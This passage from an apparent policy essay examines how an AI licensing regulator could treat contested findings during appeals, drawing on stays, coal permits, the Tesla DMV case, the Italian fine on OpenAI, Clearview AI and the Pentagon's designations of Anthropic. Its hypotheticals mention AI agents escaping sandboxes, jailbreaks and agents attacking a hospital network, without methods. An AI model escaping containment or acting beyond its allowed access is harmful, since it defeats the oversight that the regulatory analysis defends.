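If the regulator has already ruled, the developer can ask a court for a *stay*, which suspends the ruling during the appeal. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a deportation case, the Supreme Court listed four factors for courts to consider: whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will probably win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The first two matter most. When the government is the opponent, courts treat the last two as one.

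Suppose a regulator withdraws a model over a jailbreak that a second tester could not reproduce. The developer has a good chance of winning its appeal, and the public interest in keeping the model offline is weaker than it first seemed. If everyone instead agrees that the model escaped and the developer disputes only who caused it, the developer might win that argument and still fail to get a stay of the withdrawal, because the model might escape again.

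US courts do not usually consider a financial loss irreparable, because the winner can recover the money later. But companies can seldom recover lost profits from the government, so some appeals courts have treated such losses as irreparable. A frontier developer could make this argument about lost sales, although it would still have to show that it was likely to win its appeal.

A European Commission decision stays in force while a company challenges it in the EU courts, unless the court suspends it. To obtain a suspension, the company must show an arguable case and the threat of serious, irreparable harm before the final judgment, and the balance of interests must favour suspension. Financial loss rarely qualifies as such harm unless it threatens the company's survival or would permanently change its market position.

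Amazon met the first two conditions but still lost. In September 2023 the president of the EU's General Court suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish a database of the advertisements on its site. In March 2024 the vice-president of the Court of Justice reversed that order. He accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but decided that the public interest in applying the law without years of delay outweighed that harm. The public interest would be at least as strong if an AI provider tried to keep a model on the market during a safety dispute.

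The provider might also have to show that it can sue at all. A restriction or recall under Article 93 of the AI Act is formally a "request", and companies can generally challenge only measures that bind them. The provider has a good argument that the request is binding, since Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers that don't comply. It might avoid the dispute by offering safety commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

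While an appeal is pending, EU competition law is more lenient about fines than about orders to change conduct. The Commission normally accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment until the court rules on a fine. The guarantee protects public funds, but a similar guarantee from an AI developer would not prevent a dangerous model from causing harm before the judgment.

### Coal permits that depend on an appeal

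American surface coal mining law offers a detailed model for granting permission during an appeal. Under the statute published by GovInfo, a company that owns or controls a mine with a current violation cannot get a new permit until it has corrected the violation or is correcting it. eCFR's *Eligibility for provisionally issued permits*, a page of the US government's online code of regulations, adds an exception for companies that are appealing. It works as follows:

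1. The authority checks the compliance history of the applicant, its operator and the mines they control. It requests a further report on violations no more than five business days before it issues the permit.
2. If the check finds an uncorrected violation, the applicant can show that it is contesting the violation in a good-faith appeal. It must have an appeal or another accepted answer, such as an approved repair plan, for every such violation.
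3. The authority issues a provisional permit, provided that the applicant meets the other requirements and no court has already upheld the violation. The company can then start mining.
4. If the first court to rule upholds the violation, the authority must immediately begin to suspend or rescind the permit. It must do the same if the company loses its administrative appeal and does not go to court.
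5. The company receives 60 days' notice of a suspension or 120 days' notice of a rescission, according to eCFR's *Notice requirements for improvidently issued permits*. It can ask for temporary relief.
6. The company can still save the permit by correcting the violation, following an approved repair plan or showing that the authority made a mistake. Otherwise it must stop all mining under the permit.

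The exception that lets the company keep its provisional permit during an appeal ends when a court first rules against the company, unless a higher court sets that ruling aside. This is a sensible compromise between counting a finding at once and waiting until it is final. But under eCFR's *Requirements for Permits and Permit Processing*, the company can cause further delay by requesting administrative review of the notice itself. The authority then cannot suspend or rescind the permit until the reviewing office agrees that the authority should never have issued the permit.

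The exception also lets a company open a new mine without correcting a contested violation at an old one. Mine-safety law is stricter and requires an operator to fix a cited hazard even while it appeals. An AI regulator should combine the two rules by granting a provisional licence only if the developer has contained the alleged hazard.

A provisional licence works best when the new activity is separate from the disputed one. A developer contesting a finding about its coding agents might reasonably release a speech model during the appeal. But if its next coding agent will run in the same faulty test environment, a provisional licence would repeat the risk.

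The notice periods would also need to be much shorter for AI. Coal keeps its value from one season to the next, and a mining permit can run for five years, but a frontier model might be out of date within 120 days. The developer could then lose its appeal and still have sold the model for as long as anyone wanted it.

### California's stayed order against Tesla

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after a crash, but took years to decide a case about Tesla's marketing. The department alleged that from May 2021 Tesla had misled buyers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" for features that need an attentive driver. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates the accusations to November 2023. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025)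 says the department accused Tesla in 2022, so the later date may refer to an amended version.

The department often needs an administrative law judge's approval before it can discipline a licence holder, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. Judge Juliet Cox heard the Tesla case over five days in July 2025. On 20 November she proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

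On 16 December the department adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It stayed the manufacturing suspension permanently and the dealer suspension for 90 days. Other accounts of the order mention 60 days, which was Tesla's deadline to act. The Deep Dive's *Tesla Can Still Sell In California… For Now* explains that Tesla could file a statement by then that it had stopped using "Autopilot" for driver assistance, or that it had changed the feature so the car could drive itself under a recognised engineering standard. The department would answer within 15 days and, if satisfied, make the dealer stay permanent.

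Tesla did what the California DMV asked and also went to court, without losing a day of sales. Its court filing is dated 13 February 2026, one day before the deadline to seek review. Four days later, the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would avoid the suspension.

In its lawsuit, Tesla asks the court to reverse the findings and let it use the disputed names again, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). Tesla argues that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing repeated statements that they do not make the car autonomous. The department argued that the names encouraged drivers to rely on the features too much. Tesla also complains that the state baselessly portrayed it as a fraud, according to heise online's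 *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. No ruling in that suit has become public.

The stay served both sides well because the department got the change it wanted without waiting for the court, and Tesla can bring the name back if it wins. The earlier delay is harder to defend. If the department was right, buyers saw the misleading "Autopilot" label for more than four years before the order, though Tesla had at least changed the other label to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" while the case was pending.

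AI regulators could use a stay of this kind when the remedy, such as correcting a false claim about a model's safeguards, is easy to check and reverse. It would work less well for a containment failure, because a company's statement that its agents can no longer escape needs testing, while anyone can see whether a company has removed a name from its website.

### Appeals that outlast the model

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 preview and GPT-6 Astra came out an average of three and a half months apart. At that pace, OpenAI would release several new models during an ordinary legal dispute.

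| Dispute | Period measured | Length | New releases at one every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mallen* | Suspension to Supreme Court ruling | 16 months | About 5 |
| Contested mine citations in 2011 | Average from contest to decision | 20 months | About 6 |
| Tesla | November 2023 accusations to the department's decision | 25 months | About 7 |
| *Barchi* | Suspension to Supreme Court ruling | 35 months | About 10 |

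The two Supreme Court cases took unusually long, since most disputes never reach the Court. The Tesla figure, on the other hand, leaves out the lawsuit that followed. The pace of releases is based on one company in one year and may slow. Even at one release a year, the Tesla proceeding would have outlasted two models.

Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that developers earn back a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Its author was about to join OpenAI and gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible. A model that earned $100 million in its first month and 20% less each month after that would eventually earn $500 million. Suspending it for the first three months would remove $244 million, or 49% of the total, if competitors kept advancing in the meantime. Suspending it in months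 seven to nine instead would remove only $64 million.

A regulator that waits for the final decision makes the opposite mistake, because the developer could earn nearly all of the model's $500 million before the finding counted. By then, any harm from the model would probably have happened already.

The subject of a case can disappear before the case is decided. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in *Mallen*, Iowa had put the bank into receivership, and another bank was using its building as a branch. The Court decided the case anyway, partly because the old bank was still challenging the receivership. An AI developer might likewise retire a disputed model and argue that nothing remains to decide. A licensing law should let the case continue if the finding concerns the developer's honesty or controls, since those affect the next model as well. If the finding concerns only a flaw specific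 to the retired model, the regulator can usually close the case.

### A 45-day timetable

A regulator can limit how long it takes to make its own decision, even though it cannot control how long the courts take. Suppose a developer called Larkfield sells a model called L4 and has applied for approval of its successor, L5. An approved tester reports that L4's agents escaped from a sandbox in 6 of 200 runs. Larkfield says the tester left a network connection open by mistake.

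| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator sends Larkfield the allegation, the tester's financial ties and the restriction it proposes. |
| 2 | Larkfield replies. The regulator halts unsupervised agent runs of L4 but lets Larkfield go on selling it as a chatbot. |
| 4 | Larkfield receives the full transcripts and network settings, and preserves the tested version of L4. |
| 7 | The regulator appoints a second tester, and fixes the number of runs and the definition of an escape. |
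| 8–22 | The second tester repeats the test with the connection closed. |
| 25 | Both sides receive the results and have a week to comment. |
| 32 | An official who took no part in the investigation holds a hearing. |
| 40 | The official issues a written decision. |
| 45 | The interim measure expires if the official has not decided. |

The second tester may need more than 200 runs. If agents escape in 3% of independent runs, there is only about a 0.2% chance that 200 runs would produce no escape, so a clean result would strongly support Larkfield's explanation. But if the true rate were 0.5%, that chance would be about 37%, and the tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one escape.

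Suppose the second tester makes 600 runs and finds two escapes, a rate of about 0.3%. The open connection had inflated the original result, as Larkfield claimed, but it did not account for every escape. The official could continue the halt on unsupervised runs until a repaired sandbox passes another 600 runs, and approve L5 for uses that do not depend on that sandbox.

If Larkfield appeals, the narrow restriction remains in force unless a court grants a stay. L5 keeps its provisional approval until the first court ruling, as a coal permit would, but if Larkfield loses, it gets 14 days' notice instead of 60 or 120.

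If L4 earns $50 million a month and unsupervised agents bring in 40% of that, the 45-day interim measure costs Larkfield $30 million, compared with $75 million for a full suspension. The public bears the risk that the chatbot is also unsafe, so the measure is suitable only if the evidence implicates only the agents.

Automatic expiry gives the regulator a reason to finish on time, but it could end the measure while a real hazard remains because a tester fell behind. The regulator should therefore be able to ask a judge for one short extension by showing that the danger continues. Days when Larkfield is late with its evidence should not count toward the time limit, because otherwise a developer could withhold logs until the measure lapsed.

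Sometimes a regulator cannot wait even two days for a developer's reply. If agents were attacking a hospital's network, the regulator should halt them at once and hear the developer's case the next day. Anthropic's draft bill would require a judge's order first, which works only if a judge is available at any hour.

### Evidence the developer may not see

The timetable depends on Larkfield being able to examine the evidence. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic said it had received only a verbal account of the jailbreak. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the government's informal process "essentially undisputable" and wants public reasons and a way to appeal. It opposes a strict approval system like the one for drugs, but says even that would offer more protection. The Center for American Progress, which is far from Cato politically, wants similar safeguards, whichever legal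 power the government uses.

How far a developer can challenge a decision in court depends on which law the regulator uses. The main export control statute, passed in 2018, exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary rules on judicial review. A developer could probably still bring a constitutional claim, but its case would be narrower than one against an ordinary licensing decision.

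US courts have accepted secret evidence within limits. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), a federal appeals court reviewed a presidential order that made a Chinese-owned company sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government should have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond, but did not have to disclose classified material. The EU's Court of Justice set a stricter limit in its second *Kadi* judgment (2013), on sanctions against a man suspected of financing terrorism. If an authority withholds evidence even from the judges, they must decide using only what they have been given, and can uphold the sanctions only if at least one of the stated reasons has enough support.

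Governments sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a working jailbreak could help attackers, and revealing how officials learned of an attack could expose an informant. The risk of helping attackers justifies keeping the jailbreak confidential, but not withholding it from the developer, which already has the model and needs the details to repair it.

Intelligence is harder to share with the developer, as with the reported suspicion that a group linked to China had used the Fable 5 jailbreak. In such a case, the regulator could give the developer a summary, show the full evidence to a judge and let a security-cleared lawyer challenge it on the developer's behalf. The lawyer may still miss a technical mistake, because they cannot discuss the details with the company's engineers.

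The regulator can often avoid relying on secret evidence. It may have to conceal who used a jailbreak and how officials found out, but it can still test whether the jailbreak works and share the results with the developer. If the secret evidence is indispensable, it can justify a restriction of a few days while a judge examines it. The regulator should not use it to assess the developer's fitness until the developer has had a real chance to answer it.

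## What follows when a finding is overturned

A developer can get a finding overturned on appeal and still have no licence, because a regulator has already refused the licence based on that finding. The court that overturns the finding usually has no power over the refusal, which a different authority made under a different law. Whether the refusal should stand depends on why the finding was overturned and how heavily the regulator relied on it.

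### What each kind of reversal leaves standing

If a court overturns a finding because the facts were wrong, the finding should no longer count. If a regulator learns that a reported sandbox escape never happened, for example, it should also recheck any other findings from the same test. But courts often rule only that an agency failed to prove its case. The regulator may then still consider the evidence, though it usually deserves little weight.

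A procedural error can leave the evidence intact or make it nearly worthless. In 2013 the European Commission blocked the parcel company UPS from buying its rival TNT. The EU's General Court annulled that decision four years later because the Commission had changed its economic model without showing UPS the final version. UPS never had a chance to check the model for mistakes, so a later regulator could not safely rely on the results. A missed deadline does much less damage because it doesn't make the evidence less accurate. Some Italian courts annulled data protection fines for lateness until July 2026, when the country's highest court ruled that the 120-day limit applied to the notice of charges and not to the fine, according to Cyber Security 360's *I due vincoli che pesano sull'enforcement italiano del GDPR*.

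If a court overturns a finding because the agency lacked jurisdiction, it has not rejected the agency's evidence, but it probably hasn't tested that evidence either. A licensing authority with its own powers can examine the evidence for itself.

If a finding is overturned because the agency misread the law, the facts usually still stand, and lawful conduct can still reveal poor controls. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, fined the retailer DSG £500,000 in 2020 after a cyberattack that affected at least 14 million people. The parties then disputed whether DSG's duty to keep data secure covered data from which the hackers could not identify anyone. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that it did. If DSG had won that argument, the attack would still have been relevant to how well the company protected its systems.

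A ruling that only the penalty was excessive leaves the whole finding in place. The regulator needs to reconsider only if it used the size of the fine to measure how serious the violation was. When a violation is downgraded, as some were in the Brody Mining case, it still stands, but the regulator should give it less weight.

Courts often annul a decision on the first valid ground they find, so a regulator should not treat their silence about the facts as approval. An agency can also withdraw a measure without a ruling, as the Commerce Department did when it lifted the Fable 5 controls. That leaves open whether the measure was justified.

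### When another decision rests on the finding

The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Butler v. Eaton* (1891). The receiver of a failed Boston bank had sued a shareholder, Eaton, in federal court for a payment due on her shares. Eaton had already won a Massachusetts case about some of the shares, so the federal court treated that question as settled and ruled for her on those. The Supreme Court then reversed the Massachusetts judgment. It also reversed the federal judgment, which no longer had any basis, even though the lower court had been entitled to rely on the state ruling at the time.

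Eaton's opponent had appealed both judgments. In *Reed v. Allen* (1932), the losing side in a property dispute appealed only the first of two linked judgments. It won that appeal, but the Supreme Court let the second judgment stand.

Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now allows a federal court to release a party in that position from a final judgment that "is based on an earlier judgment that has been reversed or vacated". The party must ask within a reasonable time. Courts interpret "based on" narrowly, requiring that the earlier judgment helped to decide the later case directly and not only as a precedent.

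The rule covers courts, so agencies need their own version. Federal procurement rules have long let a contractor ask for a shorter ban if a court reverses the conviction or civil judgment behind it, but the official may refuse. The rules for Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, are stronger. If the federal government excluded a doctor because of a conviction that is later overturned on appeal, it must reinstate the doctor from the date the exclusion began and pay for covered treatment given in the meantime. States that excluded the doctor under their own powers do not have to reinstate the doctor.

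Automatic reinstatement suits a rule that turns on a single conviction. Fitness decisions usually rest on several facts, so an AI regulator should reopen the decision instead:

1. The developer reports the reversal, and the regulator reopens every decision that relied on the finding within 14 days.
2. An official who did not make the original decision reconsiders it, using only what survives of the finding.
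3. The regulator corrects its public register by adding the reversal, and the reason for it, beside the original entry.
4. It notifies every authority to which it sent the finding or the refusal.

Deleting the register entry would be simpler, but people who had already heard of the finding would not learn that it had been overturned. The notices matter because regulators commonly ask licence applicants about earlier refusals, and a second regulator may refuse a developer because the first one did, without seeing the finding.

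### The Italian fine on OpenAI

In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million over the launch of ChatGPT. It found that OpenAI had failed to notify it of a data breach in March 2023, had not identified a legal basis for training its models on personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, lacked age checks and had not run an information campaign the Garante had ordered. OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

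On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the Garante's entire decision on the first ground, jurisdiction, without examining the other nine. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had notified OpenAI of the charges. The judge held that the Garante should have transferred the case to the Irish regulator at that point. The Garante argued that it could keep jurisdiction over violations that had already ended, but she found no legal basis for treating them differently.

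Lawyers disagree about what happens to the allegations. ADVANT Nctm expects them to pass to the Irish regulator (*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*, 2026). The European Law Blog article *Establish, Then Escape?* questions whether Ireland has any power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the article is right, perhaps no authority can now rule on the launch. That would be unfortunate, because a commentator for the Cross-Border Data Forum who had questioned the size of the fine still thought the violations "difficult to contest on the merits".

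OpenAI probably did not plan this escape. It created the Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Garante's first order against ChatGPT. But another company could do it deliberately. *Establish, Then Escape?* gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has no EU establishment and faces about a dozen separate investigations. DeepSeek might defeat all of them by opening an office in one EU country.

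A licensing authority would have had a contested agency finding on file from November 2024. The March 2025 suspension gave it no reason to weigh the finding differently, because the judge had postponed payment without ruling on the evidence. After the annulment, it would have had to reopen any decision based on the finding, but it could not have finished that review at once because the Garante received the ruling on 19 March without the reasons. The right course would have been to stop relying on the finding immediately, wait for the reasons, and then examine the Garante's evidence afresh alongside OpenAI's reply.

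### Clearview AI's changing fortunes in Britain

The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete data about people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal reversed both measures, ruling that the company was outside the ICO's jurisdiction. A higher tribunal overturned that ruling in 2025.

The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview made two arguments. It said that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour, one of the tests for applying the law to a foreign company, and that the deletion order could end its business. The campaign group Privacy International, which intervened, says that working for foreign police forces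 does not exempt a company. No judgment has become public.

A regulator that considered only whether the finding stood at the time might have refused Clearview a licence in 2022, granted one in 2023 and reopened the matter in 2025. But the most relevant fact was never in doubt, because Clearview itself advertises a database of more than 30 billion facial images collected from public websites. A licensing authority with its own legal basis could have decided in 2022 whether a company that collects facial images this way should hold a licence, and neither tribunal ruling would have required it to reverse that decision.

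In 2023 the licensing authority would have had to record the reversal and reconsider any refusal that relied on Clearview's fine. In 2025 it should have restored the case to the file only as a contested finding, because the higher tribunal's ruling on jurisdiction did not prove a violation. While the Court of Appeal deliberates, the authority should avoid measures that it could not undo if Clearview won, such as making the company destroy its database.

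### The two designations of Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, designated the company a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The government also designated it under a separate defence procurement statute, Section 3252. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

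Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the Section 3252 designation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", which did not describe a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith. Lin also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

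On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive and that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to punish an American company for openly building safety restrictions into its products. By 13 November Anthropic had challenged this ruling as well.

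In March a licensing authority should have noticed that both designations concerned the same conduct and counted it once. After Lin's ruling, it had to strike out the Section 3252 designation and reopen anything that relied on it. Because she found retaliation, it also had reason to check independently any other accusation the same officials made against Anthropic. The September ruling left the FASCSA designation in force but added almost no evidence about Anthropic's fitness for a licence, because the court did not need to find the company dishonest or incompetent. The designation could reasonably affect a licence to supply military systems, where the buyer needs to know what the model will refuse to do, but it is a poor reason to stop Anthropic from selling Claude to the public.

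The Italian fine against OpenAI was overturned, but serious allegations about how the company handled personal data remain. The designation of Anthropic still stands, but it describes a policy that the company had announced itself. A regulator that counted only which findings survived appeal would misjudge both cases.

### A refusal that rests on three findings

Suppose a regulator refuses a licence because a containment failure recurred after a repair, the developer reported the failure late, and a tester found a jailbreak. The first finding is four times as common among unfit developers as among fit ones, the second is three times as common, and the third is 1.5 times as common. Assume for now that the findings are independent.

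As in the earlier example, the regulator starts with a 10% probability that the developer is unfit, or odds of 1 to 9. The three findings multiply the odds by 18, to 18 to 9, or a probability of 67%. If licensing an unfit developer is again four times as bad as refusing a fit one, refusal is better than a conditional licence only when the probability of unfitness is above about 44%.

| Finding that a court annuls because the facts were wrong | Probability of unfitness without it | Best decision |
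|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | Refuse |
| The jailbreak | 57% | Refuse |
| The late report | 40% | Conditional licence |
| The containment failure | 33% | Conditional licence |

The license refusal still stands if the jailbreak finding is overturned, but not if either of the other two findings is. However, if the court annuls the containment finding only because the agency lacked jurisdiction, the regulator can examine the logs itself and may reach 67% again.

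The findings may also depend on one another. If the containment failure never happened, the developer had nothing to report, so the finding that it reported late is overturned too. Only the jailbreak finding remains, and the probability drops to 14%.

No regulator will have figures this precise, but it can still ask whether it would have refused the licence without the overturned finding. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), American courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so a regulator cannot defend a refusal in court with a new argument. It should therefore explain in the original decision which findings would have justified refusal, alone or together. A stock sentence claiming that each would have been enough deserves little trust. If it is unclear whether the regulator would still have refused, it should retake the decision, since a few weeks of work does much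 less harm than keeping a fit developer out.

### Making up for lost time

Overturning a finding does not restore the months the developer spent off the market. The most useful remedy is probably priority review, which puts the developer's next application at the front of the queue. Take the model that lost $244 million of its $500 million to a suspension in its first three months. Suppose its successor has the same prospects and approval normally takes three months. Cutting the wait to one month would be worth $144 million to the developer, more than half of what it lost.

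The regulator should run all the usual tests and shorten only the waiting time. Rivals may have to wait a little longer, which is a minor drawback if only a handful of developers apply.

Fee refunds are easy to justify but small. The regulator should refund the application fee and reconsider the refused application for free, even if another agency made the mistake, because the developer should not pay twice for one decision.

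Overturning a finding cannot undo every loss it caused. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified Pentagon systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic. Even a complete victory in court would not restore Anthropic's head start.

### Compensation and official immunity

Damages could cover such losses, but American law rarely allows them. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits some suits against the government, but not those over officials' use of policy discretion, even if they abused it. Suing officials personally is not much easier. Arthur Economou, a commodities dealer, persuaded a court to overturn a disciplinary order because the Department of Agriculture had skipped its customary warning letter. He then sued the officials for $32 million. In *Butz v. Economou* (1978), the Supreme Court gave absolute immunity to officials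 who decide to bring such cases, present the evidence or judge them. Other officials generally have a weaker immunity that does not protect them if they violate clearly established rights.

European law is more open to damages claims in principle, but UPS recovered nothing. It sought about €1.7 billion after the annulment, when FedEx had already bought TNT. The General Court accepted that withholding the economic model was a serious breach but found that UPS had not proved that the breach caused its losses.

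The main argument for immunity is that liability would make regulators timid, and it is a strong one in AI licensing. A regulator that paid for wrongful refusals, but not for the harm done by developers it wrongly licensed, would have a financial reason to license too many. On the figures above, one mistaken suspension could cost $244 million, which would frighten any agency that had to pay it from its own budget. Large developers could also use the threat of a claim to bargain over conditions.

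Complete immunity would instead leave the developer to bear the whole cost of the regulator's carelessness. A reasonable compromise would be capped compensation from general government funds, so that neither the official nor the agency pays. The law could limit it to cases in which the regulator withheld evidence, ignored a test that contradicted the finding or missed its own deadline. A regulator that weighed a contested finding carefully but got it wrong would owe priority review and a refund, but no damages. Some blameless developers would therefore bear losses so that regulators can act before appeals end.

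### When the finding is upheld after the licence

A regulator can also make the reverse error, by granting a licence despite a contested finding that a court later upholds. It should then reopen the licence as it would a refusal. Immediate revocation makes sense if the developer concealed the dispute or the hazard remains. It is harder to justify otherwise, because the developer may have fixed the problem during the appeal and customers who relied on the licence need time to adjust. The original licence should reserve the regulator's right to act on the outcome of the appeal, as the FCC's conditional grants do.

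By the time of the ruling, the developer may have earned nearly all the revenue it will ever get from the original model. The regulator should therefore focus on whether the developer's current models have the same weakness, and attach any new conditions to those models.

The regulator could also require a financial guarantee when it grants the licence, adapting the condition the Rome judge attached to suspending OpenAI's fine. The guarantee would compensate outsiders for harm from the alleged weakness if the finding was upheld, and would lapse if it was overturned. A guarantee suits only disputes over limited, repairable harm.

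A regulator's win on appeal may not end the dispute. After the ICO won its appeal over DSG, the case went back to the first tribunal, which must apply the law to the facts of a cyberattack that led to a fine in 2020. A licensing authority in that position should review the evidence at each renewal, because several licences could expire before the courts resolve the case.
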